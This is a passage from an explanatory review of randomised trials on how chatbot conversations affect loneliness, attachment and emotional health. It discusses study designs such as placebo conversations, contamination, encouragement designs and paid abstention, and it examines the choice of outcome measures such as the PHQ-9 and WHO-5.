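The first interval is narrow enough to make it unlikely that friendliness improves emotional health by more than 0.05 SD, which is about a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9 if the SD is 5. (Equivalence testing, a formal way of showing that a difference is too small to matter, would require choosing that threshold beforehand.) But people with the colder chatbots also had something to talk to every weekday, so the result does not show that an ordinary chatbot has no effect.

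Talking about emotional and personal matters was slightly worse for emotional health than talking about politics, by 0.06 SD (interval 0.01 to 0.11). That is about 0.3 points on the PHQ-9, too little for anyone to notice. This may be because people who discuss their problems every day think about them more, or because arguing about policy is stimulating.

A third possible explanation is that participants filled in the final questionnaire in the same session as their last conversation. In the UK advice trial, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower straight afterwards, but that gap had almost gone by the follow-up. Part of the difference between emotional and political talk may be a similar dip that would have disappeared within days. A second questionnaire a few weeks after the last conversation would have shown whether the difference lasted.

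Participants' mood after a conversation was 2.5 points higher with the friendlier chatbots than with the colder ones, after adjusting for their mood beforehand. This advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health.

In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues looked at four outcomes: loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that causes trouble in a person's life. They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four:

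| Outcome | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Personal, non-personal or open-ended talk |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Socialising with people | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Emotional dependence | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Problematic use | No significant effect | No significant effect |

With about 327 people in each mode and in each kind of conversation, the trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.25 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1 standard deviations. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that an engaging voice does not make people much lonelier than text does, but weak evidence that the two have the same effect on loneliness.

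The students in the UBC trial completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15. Those who had texted another student were less lonely than at the start and less lonely than those who had written in a journal, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). Those who had chatted with Sam were about as lonely as the journal group.

A single sentence a day is an easy comparison to beat. The chatbot group exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day with Sam, which was designed to listen and express care. If attention and a daily routine were enough to relieve loneliness, that group should have had an advantage. But with about 99 students in each group, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 SD, the average for mental health apps, unless adjusting for starting scores made its estimate much more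 precise. A modest benefit from Sam is therefore still possible.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that three weeks with Replika did not significantly change loneliness, social health or relationships compared with playing word games. Their social health questionnaire covered, for example, whether people felt they belonged in their community. A few weeks of chatting might not change that, even if people felt less alone in the evenings. With about 91 people per group, the trial also had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 SD.

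Timing probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points out of 100. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC trial, told 404 Media that people feel less lonely or more connected if researchers ask them right after the interaction. In Li's trial, students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of these conversations did not make them less lonely.

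### Why did texting a stranger help?

The UBC researchers suspect that people feel less lonely when they can also give support. They analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to give or withhold support. Researchers could test part of it by comparing Sam with a version that describes troubles of its own and asks for advice.

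A simpler explanation is that the other student was a potential friend. Petrova reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or lunch. Sam could do none of this, so the trial compared texting a chatbot with texting someone who might become a friend.

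Li advises lonely people to reach out to a classmate, a neighbour or a barista. Only reaching out to a classmate resembles what the students did. They exchanged messages with the same person every day for two weeks, which is much more contact than a chat with a barista.

Showing that a stranger does better than a chatbot also requires comparing those two groups directly. Suppose loneliness fell by 3 points in the texting group and 2 points in the chatbot group. The first fall might be statistically significant and the second not, even though the groups differed by only one point. UBC Psychology says only that texting a person "may" reduce loneliness more than chatting with a chatbot.

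Pairing students also means that partners' scores are not independent, because a student may feel lonelier if their partner stops replying. The roughly 99 students in this group make only about 50 pairs, and an analysis that ignored the pairing would usually give too narrow a confidence interval.

### Twenty conversations compared with one

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 new participants to find out whether a month of conversation was better than almost none. Each participant had a single session with the chatbot and no further conversations in the study. About 87% returned for a final questionnaire roughly a month later.

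Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbot versions and topics, but they did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Someone who signs up for a month of weekday sessions may be more settled, more conscientious or more in need of money than someone who signs up for a single session. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, and the researchers adjusted for starting scores, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

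After the month, people who had talked about emotional matters had about the same emotional health as those who had a single session (a difference of 0.01 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who had talked about politics were better off by 0.09 SD, according to the paper, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25.

Those last figures cannot all be right. In this kind of analysis, an estimate should lie at the midpoint of its confidence interval, but the midpoint here is about 0.17. The interval is also much wider than the one for emotional talk, though the groups were almost the same size.

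For political talk, the interval is more likely to be wrong than the estimate. If political talk was 0.09 SD better than a single session and emotional talk was 0.01 SD better, the difference is 0.08 SD, close to the 0.06 SD found in the randomised comparison. If the estimate for political talk were instead 0.17 SD, the difference would be about 0.16 SD, which would conflict with the randomised result. An interval around 0.09 SD that was as wide as the one for emotional talk would run from about 0.03 to 0.15 SD.

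Even with that correction, this comparison cannot show that debating policy with a chatbot is good for people. The people in the month-long trial had a regular paid task, and they answered the final questions during a session that included a conversation. The others had not talked to the chatbot for weeks. Kirk and colleagues describe emotional conversations as a possible "opportunity cost", meaning that people might have spent the time on something better for them. This interpretation fits the results, but it depends on accepting that political conversations are beneficial.

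The paper's abstract goes further and says that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. The randomised comparisons cannot support this, because everyone in them used the chatbot. The comparison with the single-session group could, but only for emotional talk, and only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

### Friendlier chatbots made people more attached

Kirk and colleagues found clearer effects on attachment than on wellbeing. At the end of each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they were that that week's conversations were over. This question comes closest to measuring emotional dependence. People with the friendlier chatbots scored six points higher than those with the colder ones.

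The table gives the differences on four other ratings, also out of 100.

| Rating | Friendlier minus colder chatbots | Emotional minus political talk |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The effect of emotional talk on reliance is partly a result of how reliance was measured. Participants reported whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone whose chatbot spends the week arguing for a change in tax policy has fewer reasons to answer yes to either question. This problem does not affect the results for friendliness, because the warm and cold chatbots covered the same mix of topics.

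The wish for future companionship is also easier to interpret, because the researchers asked about it both before and after the month. A single session made no clear difference to this wish a month later, so the effect may depend on repeated conversation. Liking, attachment and the wish for companionship were all strongest at a moderate dose of 0.5, which is close to that of current chatbots.

Attachment is not necessarily harmful, since people also miss their friends. Kirk and colleagues worry because people became sadder about the conversations ending while enjoying them less. In the first session, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, with every version of the chatbot. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting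 it, and the researchers see signs that people kept wanting the conversations while liking them less.

The trend in sadness is less convincing than the difference between the chatbots. Sadness rose by about two points a week on average, but mostly because it jumped in week 4, the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. The same question therefore had a different meaning that week than in earlier weeks, when the conversations had stopped only for the weekend.

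The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and sadness had risen or fallen. For 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency". A friendlier chatbot raised the share of people with this pattern by about four percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. Discussing emotional matters with a friendlier chatbot, rather than politics with a colder one, led to one extra person in every 11 showing the pattern.

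That label sounds more alarming than the pattern behind it. The main analysis counted a person whose sadness rose slightly and whose liking fell slightly the same as someone who could hardly bear to stop. The jump in the final week would also have pushed some people into this category. The figure of one in 11 is an early sign worth following up with a proper questionnaire on dependence, not an estimate of how many people a friendly chatbot harms.

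The researchers also observed whether participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. It implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to do so after a month. This comparison is not randomised either.

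Friendlier and colder chatbots did not differ clearly in how many people said goodbye to them, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye partly out of politeness or curiosity, so a goodbye is not a pure measure of attachment.

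In the UBC trial, few students kept talking to Sam after the study ended, while students with a human partner were the most likely to keep texting. Two weeks of Sam's warmth did not create a lasting habit, but this may not hold for students who are very lonely at the start, because most participants said they rarely felt isolated.

### Heavy users did worse, but nobody assigned heavy use

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse on the same four outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Although the trial was randomised, this result does not show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned the mode and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to continue beyond the five-minute minimum.

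Suppose 100 people use a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. Over a month, 20 of them go through something painful, such as a break-up, and end up four points lonelier. Of those 20, 15 turn to the chatbot for long conversations. So do 15 of the other 80, because they enjoy it. On average, the 30 heavy users end up two points lonelier and the 70 light users 0.3 points lonelier. Loneliness caused half of the heavy use, but comparing the two groups makes it look as if the chatbot made its heavy users 1.7 points lonelier.

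Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this error, because the break-ups happened later. OpenAI acknowledges that the link between long daily use and worse outcomes is a correlation. The same applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing as company, were more dependent on it. Trust may lead to dependence, but people who depend on a chatbot may also come to trust it.

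The problem is harder to see when researchers compare conditions among heavy users. After Fang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but not the heavy users within them. People who spend an hour a day on small talk with ChatGPT may differ in many ways from those who spend it discussing their marriage. The paper's revised abstract replaces these early findings and reports no significant effects of the conditions.

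Guingrich and Graziano's most prominent finding has a similar limitation. People who were keener to connect with others tended to see Replika as more human, and people who saw it as more human said it had a greater impact on their social lives. The researchers propose that wanting to connect leads people to see Replika as more human, and that seeing it this way increases its social impact. But they did not randomly assign how human Replika seemed, so people who are quick to form bonds might score high on all three measures.

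Their main measure of impact also does not distinguish harm from benefit. Participants rated the effect on their relationships from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful), and the researchers used the distance from the neutral score of 4. Someone who gave Replika a 7 therefore had the same score as someone who gave it a 1. Guingrich and Graziano call their finding a possible cause for concern, but a greater impact on this scale could equally be beneficial.

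Researchers would have to randomly assign people to heavy use to learn whether it is harmful. The second randomisation in the Mindsurf trial came closest to this, but few of the women were heavy users by then. Dunigan Folk, a co-author of the UBC trial, told 404 Media about a separate, non-randomised study in which chatbot use and loneliness each seemed to predict the other. He warned against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could increase both.

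### Do differences in design explain the results?

The trials differ most clearly on attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that people became more attached to a friendlier chatbot, while Fang and colleagues found that neither an engaging voice nor personal conversation significantly affected emotional dependence. These results are compatible because Kirk and colleagues tested a much larger difference in warmth. Their colder versions were deliberately distant, whereas everyone in the other trial talked to the same model, GPT-4o, which is fairly warm even on non-personal topics.

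The ChatGPT trial was also smaller. If ratings of sadness have an SD of about 30 points, the six-point effect of friendliness is 0.2 SD. A trial with 327 people in each group would have about a 72% chance of detecting it, or less after correcting for several outcomes. Voice and text probably differ by less than 0.2 SD.

The only clear reduction in loneliness across the four trials came from contact with another person. Daily chatting made no detectable difference in the two trials that had a comparison group without a chatbot, UBC's and Guingrich and Graziano's, but both were small. In the two larger trials, changing the chatbot's manner, voice or memory made little difference to how people felt after a month. None of the four trials compared a month of ordinary ChatGPT use with a month without it in a large randomised sample, so a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

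The purpose-built chatbots Mindsurf and Kai did better, reducing depression by about 0.3 SD compared with a waitlist. Several differences between the trials could explain this. The people in the Mindsurf and Kai trials were distressed at the start, so they had more room to improve. They had signed up for help, and the chatbots taught them techniques from therapy. Products also tend to look better when compared with a waitlist than with word games or a journal. Kirk and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI, excluding products trained for therapy.

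Choice may matter too, as it did in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. In all four trials, researchers told people how to spend their time, so the average results could hide a benefit to a minority who would have chosen a chatbot anyway.

Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, thinks that chatbots might be more valuable to people who have few chances to meet others, such as isolated older adults, than to university students, who have many. A trial of that idea would need to recruit people who are lonely at the start and want to try a chatbot, and follow them for longer than a month, since both friendship and dependence take time to develop.

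## What should a general-purpose chatbot be compared with?

Weak comparison groups can exaggerate an app's benefit. With a chatbot that people use for everything, each comparison also answers a different question.

| The comparison group gets | Example from the chatbot trials | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Replika or word games | Does having the chatbot help? |
| Small talk with the same chatbot | GPT-4o on problems or on hobbies | Does talking about problems help? |
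| A journal | Sam or one written sentence a day | Is the chatbot better than a cheap habit? |
| A human stranger | Sam or a fellow student | Can the chatbot replace company? |
| A colder version of the chatbot | Llama steered to be friendly or distant | Does warmth help? |

In earlier studies, people felt better after talking to a chatbot, but either discussing a problem or simply having a supportive partner could have caused the improvement. To separate the two, Luettgau and colleagues used a comparison group that discussed hobbies with the chatbot. This comparison can help somebody decide what to discuss with ChatGPT, but deciding whether to use it at all requires a comparison with people who don't use a chatbot.

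Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to have no AI. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions was slightly lower among people with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). This difference doesn't show whether either chatbot left people less satisfied than having no chatbot, although the title could give that impression.

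Two interventions that perform equally well in a trial can also differ in how likely people are to keep using them. In the trial by UBC Psychology, chatting with Sam relieved loneliness no better than keeping a journal, but students in the journal group were the least likely to continue once the study ended. A chatbot that matches a journal over two weeks might still do more good over a year if people keep using it.

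Even comparison groups that aren't assigned a chatbot can differ. Guingrich and Graziano gave theirs word games, but they cite an earlier trial whose comparison group could use AI and the internet as usual. That earlier trial tested whether assigned conversations add anything to people's existing habits, which may already include talking to ChatGPT.

### Is a placebo conversation possible?

A placebo pill leaves out the drug. It is much harder to say what a placebo conversation should leave out.

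The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum gave the best-known answer in *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry* (1986), which argued that the standard vocabulary was confused and proposed a new definition of a placebo. The definition starts from a theory of how a treatment works. Grünbaum called the ingredients that the theory credits with the improvement "characteristic" and the rest "incidental". In the antidepressant Prozac, fluoxetine is characteristic and the colour of the pill is incidental. A treatment is a placebo for a disorder if none of its characteristic ingredients helps with that disorder. Sugar can therefore be a placebo for depression and a real treatment for low blood sugar.

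Holman (2015), in *Why Most Sugar Pills Are Not Placebos*, uses knee surgery to show that what counts as a placebo depends on the theory of how the treatment works. In a trial published in 2002, surgeons made only incisions in one group of patients with arthritis, also washed out the joint in a second group, and both washed out the joint and removed damaged tissue in a third. Surgeons who think removing tissue helps should regard washing as the placebo, while those who credit the washing should regard the incisions as the placebo. The trial found no difference between washing and removing tissue, which alone would count against the first theory but not the second. The results counted against both theories only because washing also did no better than incisions.

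The developers of a purpose-built chatbot usually have a theory of how it helps people. If they think it helps through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, researchers can compare it with a sham version that keeps the friendly chat but leaves out the exercises. ChatGPT comes with no such theory, so researchers have to choose one, and the meaning of a trial's result depends on their choice.

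In the UK advice trial, people who discussed their problems ended up no better off than people who discussed hobbies. If good advice is the characteristic ingredient, the hobby conversation was a fairly good placebo, because it used the same model for the same 20 minutes, and the result suggests that the advice had no lasting benefit. But if patient, friendly attention is what helps, both groups received the treatment, and we would expect them to do equally well.

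On this theory, a comparison chatbot that listens warmly is itself the treatment. Removing the attention does not solve the problem, because a chatbot that ignores what people tell it is a different product, and they will notice.

*The relativity of 'placebos'* (Howick, 2016) describes a much-cited review of placebo effects that accepted whatever trial reports had labelled a placebo, including conversations about hobbies, pets, football and daily events. The psychologist Irving Kirsch objected to grouping these conversations with dummy pills. If a chat about someone's dog cheers them up, counting it as a placebo makes placebos look stronger and the treatment look weaker.

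### The dispute in psychotherapy

Kirsch went further in a 2016 article with Bruce Wampold and John Kelley. They argued that in medicine, placebo effects are those that do not come from a treatment's physical properties. Psychotherapy has no relevant physical properties, so by that definition all its effects are placebo effects. They concluded that in trials of psychotherapy the placebo effect "cannot and should not be controlled".

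Blease (2018), in *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, replies that this stretches the word "placebo" too far. Learning to question a gloomy thought is a psychological event, but that does not make it a placebo effect. In a trial, a placebo is a comparison that imitates the treatment except for the ingredient under test. Blease argues that designing one for psychotherapy is possible in principle but very hard in practice.

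A second argument starts from evidence that different kinds of psychotherapy work about equally well. Many researchers infer that the benefit comes largely from **common factors**, the features that therapies share, such as an empathetic therapist and the patient's confidence in that therapist. If those features are incidental, psychotherapy itself starts to look like a placebo. Blease answers that therapists' own theories usually treat empathy as essential, which makes it characteristic rather than incidental. Enck and Zipfel (2019), in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, similarly argue that the frequency and intensity of contact with a therapist have specific effects in psychotherapy, although such contact counts as background in a drug trial.

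Matching every common factor would be a huge task. *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* cites a count of 89, and a sham that reproduced them all would be hard to distinguish from therapy.

Blease's position seems the most useful for chatbots. Researchers can design a placebo conversation for a specific ingredient if they first state what it is, but not for "talking to ChatGPT" as a whole. To test advice, for example, they can use warm small talk as the placebo.

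Holman adds a condition that many comparisons would fail. The control must leave out the characteristic ingredient, and people in both groups must also have the same beliefs about which treatment they are getting. In Holman's thought experiment, healers rub patients with sandstone, which they believe is a cure, or with amethyst, which they believe does nothing. The sandstone leaves scratches, so those patients know they have the "real" treatment, and their hopes make them feel better. A curt chatbot used as a control could cause the same error if its users guessed that they had the control.

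### Changing one ingredient at a time

Researchers can avoid deciding what counts as a placebo. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (Locher, Gaab and Blease, 2018) describes dismantling studies, which compare a full treatment with the same treatment minus one ingredient, and additive studies, which add an ingredient to a standard treatment. Both designs test whether the ingredient makes a difference, so researchers don't have to claim that the rest of the treatment is inert.

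The eight advice groups in the UK trial worked this way, since researchers could add personal details to the chatbot's instructions and change nothing else. The dose-response trial by Kirk and colleagues extended the idea by varying friendliness in steps. People found the colder chatbots almost as helpful as the friendlier ones, which scored only 0.2 points out of 100 higher. But they rated the friendlier ones 14 points more like a friend and less like a tool.

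This approach also has weaknesses. Locher and colleagues report that meta-analyses of such studies in psychotherapy have found little evidence that full treatments work better than partial ones. The missing ingredients may be useless. But if warmth and good advice can each comfort someone without the other, removing either one will change little even if both help. The trials may also have been too small to detect the difference between two versions of a working treatment, which is likely to be modest.

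Ingredients are also hard to separate in a conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the friendlier chatbots as more personalised, by 13 points out of 100, even when those chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to vary agreement alone by giving all their chatbots identical instructions on tone and style. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants still felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them 0.54 SD more emotional support than the neutral one, so people seem to experience agreement as a kind of warmth.

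Researchers can also vary only what people expect, as proposed earlier for apps. Locher and colleagues describe a trial that did this with an online writing exercise. The researchers told one group that the exercise would improve their mood in the long run, and the other that mood merely affected how well people did the exercise. Negative feelings fell over the long term only in the first group. The participants were healthy, so the result may not apply to people in distress, but a chatbot trial could easily copy the design.

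### When the comparison group uses a chatbot too

All these designs are vulnerable to **contamination**, which occurs when members of the comparison group use the intervention, or something like it, on their own. Researchers can withhold an experimental app, but they can't easily keep people from using ChatGPT, which many already have on their phones.

Suppose researchers give half their participants a chatbot and suggest that they use it for emotional support. In this access group, 85% do so, but 35% of the comparison group use a chatbot for support anyway, close to the share in the UK survey described earlier. If such use raises wellbeing by 0.20 SD, the average gain is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 SD in the access group and 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 SD in the comparison group, so the groups differ by only 0.10 SD.

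By the formula given earlier, halving the difference quadruples the sample the trial needs. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as the difference shrinks, assuming a constant 85% of the access group use the chatbot.

| Comparison group using a chatbot for support | Difference between the groups | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 SD | 540 |
| 35% | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
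| 60% | 0.05 SD | 6,280 |

Researchers can recover the effect of use by dividing the difference in wellbeing by the difference in use:

effect of use = 0.10 ÷ (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.20 SD

This is the complier average causal effect described earlier, except that both groups now include chatbot users. It is the average effect on people who would use a chatbot for support only if the researchers gave them access. Suppose that 50% of people fit this description, while 35% would use a chatbot in either group and 15% would use it in neither. Random assignment changes only the behaviour of that 50%, so the whole difference between the groups must come from them.

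Dividing increases the estimate but also widens its confidence interval, so it does not make a small trial more informative. With 1,570 people per group, the interval is 0.03 to 0.17 for a difference of 0.10 SD, and 0.06 to 0.34 for the estimated effect of use. With 390 per group, the interval for the effect of use would be −0.08 to 0.48.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that could easily fail in a chatbot trial. Assignment must affect wellbeing only by changing whether people use a chatbot for support. If the offer itself gave everyone in the access group hope, and this raised their wellbeing by 0.02 SD, the estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.24. The same kind of error would arise if access made existing users talk to the chatbot more often, since the formula counts them as users either way. The calculation also assumes that nobody stops using a chatbot because the researchers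 suggested using one.

Researchers must also measure chatbot use accurately. If 35% of the comparison group used a chatbot but only 15% reported it, the researchers would divide the measured effect by 0.70 and get 0.14 SD. Usage records would help only if they showed what the conversations were about.

The most serious limitation is that the estimate leaves out the 35% who would use a chatbot for support anyway. Most of the public debate is about these people, who already confide in ChatGPT. Studying them requires changing something about a product they already use.

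### Trials for people who already have a chatbot

In an **encouragement design**, researchers leave everyone's access alone and randomly assign a nudge, such as a weekly message suggesting that people talk to a chatbot when they feel low. They compare outcomes between everyone who got the nudge and everyone who did not, then divide that difference by the difference in use. This suits a product that nobody can withhold, but nudges tend to have weak effects on use. If messages raised emotional use from 35% to 45%, a true effect of 0.20 SD would produce a difference of only 0.02 SD between the groups, and the trial would need about 39,000 people per group. A company with millions of users could run it, but few universities could. The message must also affect outcomes only by changing chatbot use, and a weekly reminder to notice one's feelings might well affect them directly.

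A more practical approach is to let everyone keep the chatbot and randomly assign them versions that differ in warmth, memory or voice. The MIT Media Lab describes its ChatGPT trial as a test of how particular features and types of use affect people. Such trials answer a question developers face every time they change a model, which is how the change will affect users.

Contamination affects feature trials as well, because people who dislike their version can use another chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to keep using. If 30% of the people assigned to a neutral chatbot took their personal problems to a more flattering one, the measured difference would fall by 30% and the trial would need about twice as many people.

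### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also pay existing users to give up a product for a while. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They randomised 1,661 US users and paid one group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and knew less about the news, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 SD. Reliably detecting an effect this small takes a large sample, and a later social media trial recruited about 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025).

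*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to chatbots. The researchers asked 625 US adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. Some gave them up for 14 days. The comparison group gave them up for one day, so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

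Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, or about one point on the UCLA scale if its SD is 10 points. People in the 14-day group also reported meeting more people in person. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. This is some evidence against a placebo effect, since people who expected to benefit from a break might have reported improvements on these measures too.

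Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% avoided AI throughout. Dividing 0.10 by 0.81 gives an effect of about 0.12 SD for full abstention. This is probably a slight overestimate, because someone who sent a single message counted as breaking the rule but may still have benefited.

Uneven dropout makes the result less certain. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group. Calculating Lee bounds would mean removing about 13.5% of the remaining 14-day group to equalise the completion rates. Even if starting scores explained two-thirds of the variation in final scores, the bounds would lie about 0.15 SD either side of the estimate, which is wide enough to include zero. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting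 the data for dropout, but that method cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving. The larger bonus could also have affected final scores directly, for example by paying for a few evenings out.

Among the 442 people who answered two weeks after the study, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. They also reported using AI much less. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ clearly in messages sent or time spent. Although the records come from fewer people and cover only ChatGPT, the mismatch suggests that some participants may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

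The Replika trial found no change in loneliness when people added ten minutes of conversation with a companion chatbot to their day. This does not necessarily conflict with the result of the abstention trial, which took away a tool that people used for work, shopping and recipes. Some participants in the abstention trial said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead, although 42% of the comments about social life described little or no change.

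Stopping chatbot use is also not simply the reverse of starting it. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. But they did not randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

Paid abstention has a selection problem too, because it includes only people who accept the payment. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (Collis and Eggers, 2022) cites research finding that the median US Facebook user in 2017 wanted about $48 to give up the site for a month. Zhao and colleagues offered $40 a week and accepted only people willing to stop for that amount. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they have nobody else might refuse, so the trial would not measure how losing it affects them.

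The larger limitation for emotional support is that participants mostly gave up other uses of ChatGPT. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore provides evidence about ordinary ChatGPT use, but very little about confiding in it. A closer test would recruit people who already use a chatbot for support and ask a randomly chosen group to stop only those conversations. A browser extension can't block conversations by subject, so the researchers would have to rely on participants to report honestly whether they had stopped, or have access to what they wrote.

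## Which outcomes would show that wellbeing has improved?

In the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants, loneliness fell slightly but general wellbeing did not clearly change, so whether the break helped depends on the outcome. For a general-purpose chatbot, the best measure of benefit is usually a wellbeing questionnaire given some weeks after people start using it, because most people have too few symptoms for a depression scale to show an improvement.

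### Most people have little room to improve on the PHQ-9

Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2024) gave the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire to a representative sample of 2,519 people in Germany (*Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9*). Even in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, 41% scored 0, the best possible score, and 79% scored 4 or less. Only 6% reached 10, the usual cutoff for probable depression. This clustering at 0, called a **floor effect**, also appears in a national Korean sample of 10,759 people (*Normative data and psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*).

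If a chatbot cut everyone's symptom score by a fifth, patients who would otherwise average 14 points would improve by 2.8 points, or 0.56 SD if the SD is 5. The published percentiles for the German sample imply an average of about 2.7 points and an SD of about 3.9, so the same chatbot would improve that group's average by only 0.5 points, or 0.14 SD. By the formula given earlier, a trial would need about 50 people per group to detect the benefit in patients, but about 800 per group to detect it in the general public.

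However, nearly everyone has room to get worse on the PHQ-9, so it is more useful for detecting harm than benefit in a trial with the general public.

### What the other questionnaires can show

The WHO-5 has much less of this problem. *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (Kliem, Lohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 67.6 out of 100 (SD 23) in a separate German survey of 2,515 people. Only 8% had the top score, and 87% had room to gain at least 10 points.

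| Outcome | Period it covers | Advantage in a trial with the public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Past two weeks | Can detect worsening | Many people already have the best score |
| WHO-5 | Past two weeks | Room to move in both directions | Does not show what changed in someone's life |
| Life satisfaction | Life as a whole | Reflects people's overall judgement | Slow to change |
| Loneliness | Usually no fixed period | Close to what companion chatbots promise | Can fall even if people see less of each other |
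| Momentary mood | Right now | Responds within minutes | May fade within hours |

These outcomes overlap but cannot replace one another. In the German survey, WHO-5 scores correlated at −0.64 with a short depression scale and −0.54 with a short loneliness scale. Loneliness therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in WHO-5 scores.

Whether a product appears to work can depend on which outcome is measured. Schwartz and colleagues describe a trial that compared ten days of Headspace with a list-making app. Which app people received accounted for about 7% of the variation in how their positive mood changed, but 1% for negative mood and 0.3% for life satisfaction. That result might satisfy someone who wants a short-term lift in mood, but not someone who wants a better life.

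Chatbot researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Jabir and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of purpose-built chatbots, which used five self-report questionnaires on average. One study used 16. Of the 203 outcome measures, 57 concerned psychiatric symptoms, but only four concerned social functioning and only four concerned adverse events.

An established questionnaire that reliably separates depressed people from others may still be a poor choice for a trial, because it may miss a modest improvement over a month. Jabir and colleagues found that researchers had cited some evidence of validity for 96 of the measures, but had cited evidence that the measure can detect change for only about eight. Most clinical outcomes were measured just twice, before and after the program. Only 20 of 123 also had a later follow-up, typically two to twelve weeks after the program ended.

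### Feeling better tonight and being better off next month

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots left people 2.5 points happier on a 100-point scale after a conversation than colder ones, yet emotional health was the same in both groups after a month. Both results can be correct. If the lift in mood lasted two hours, it would raise that day's average over 16 waking hours by about 0.3 points, too little to detect with a questionnaire about the past two weeks.

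The two outcomes can also move in opposite directions. An unpleasant conversation about debt may lead someone to call their bank, which spares them months of worry. Someone else may have a soothing chat instead of phoning a friend who would have helped more.

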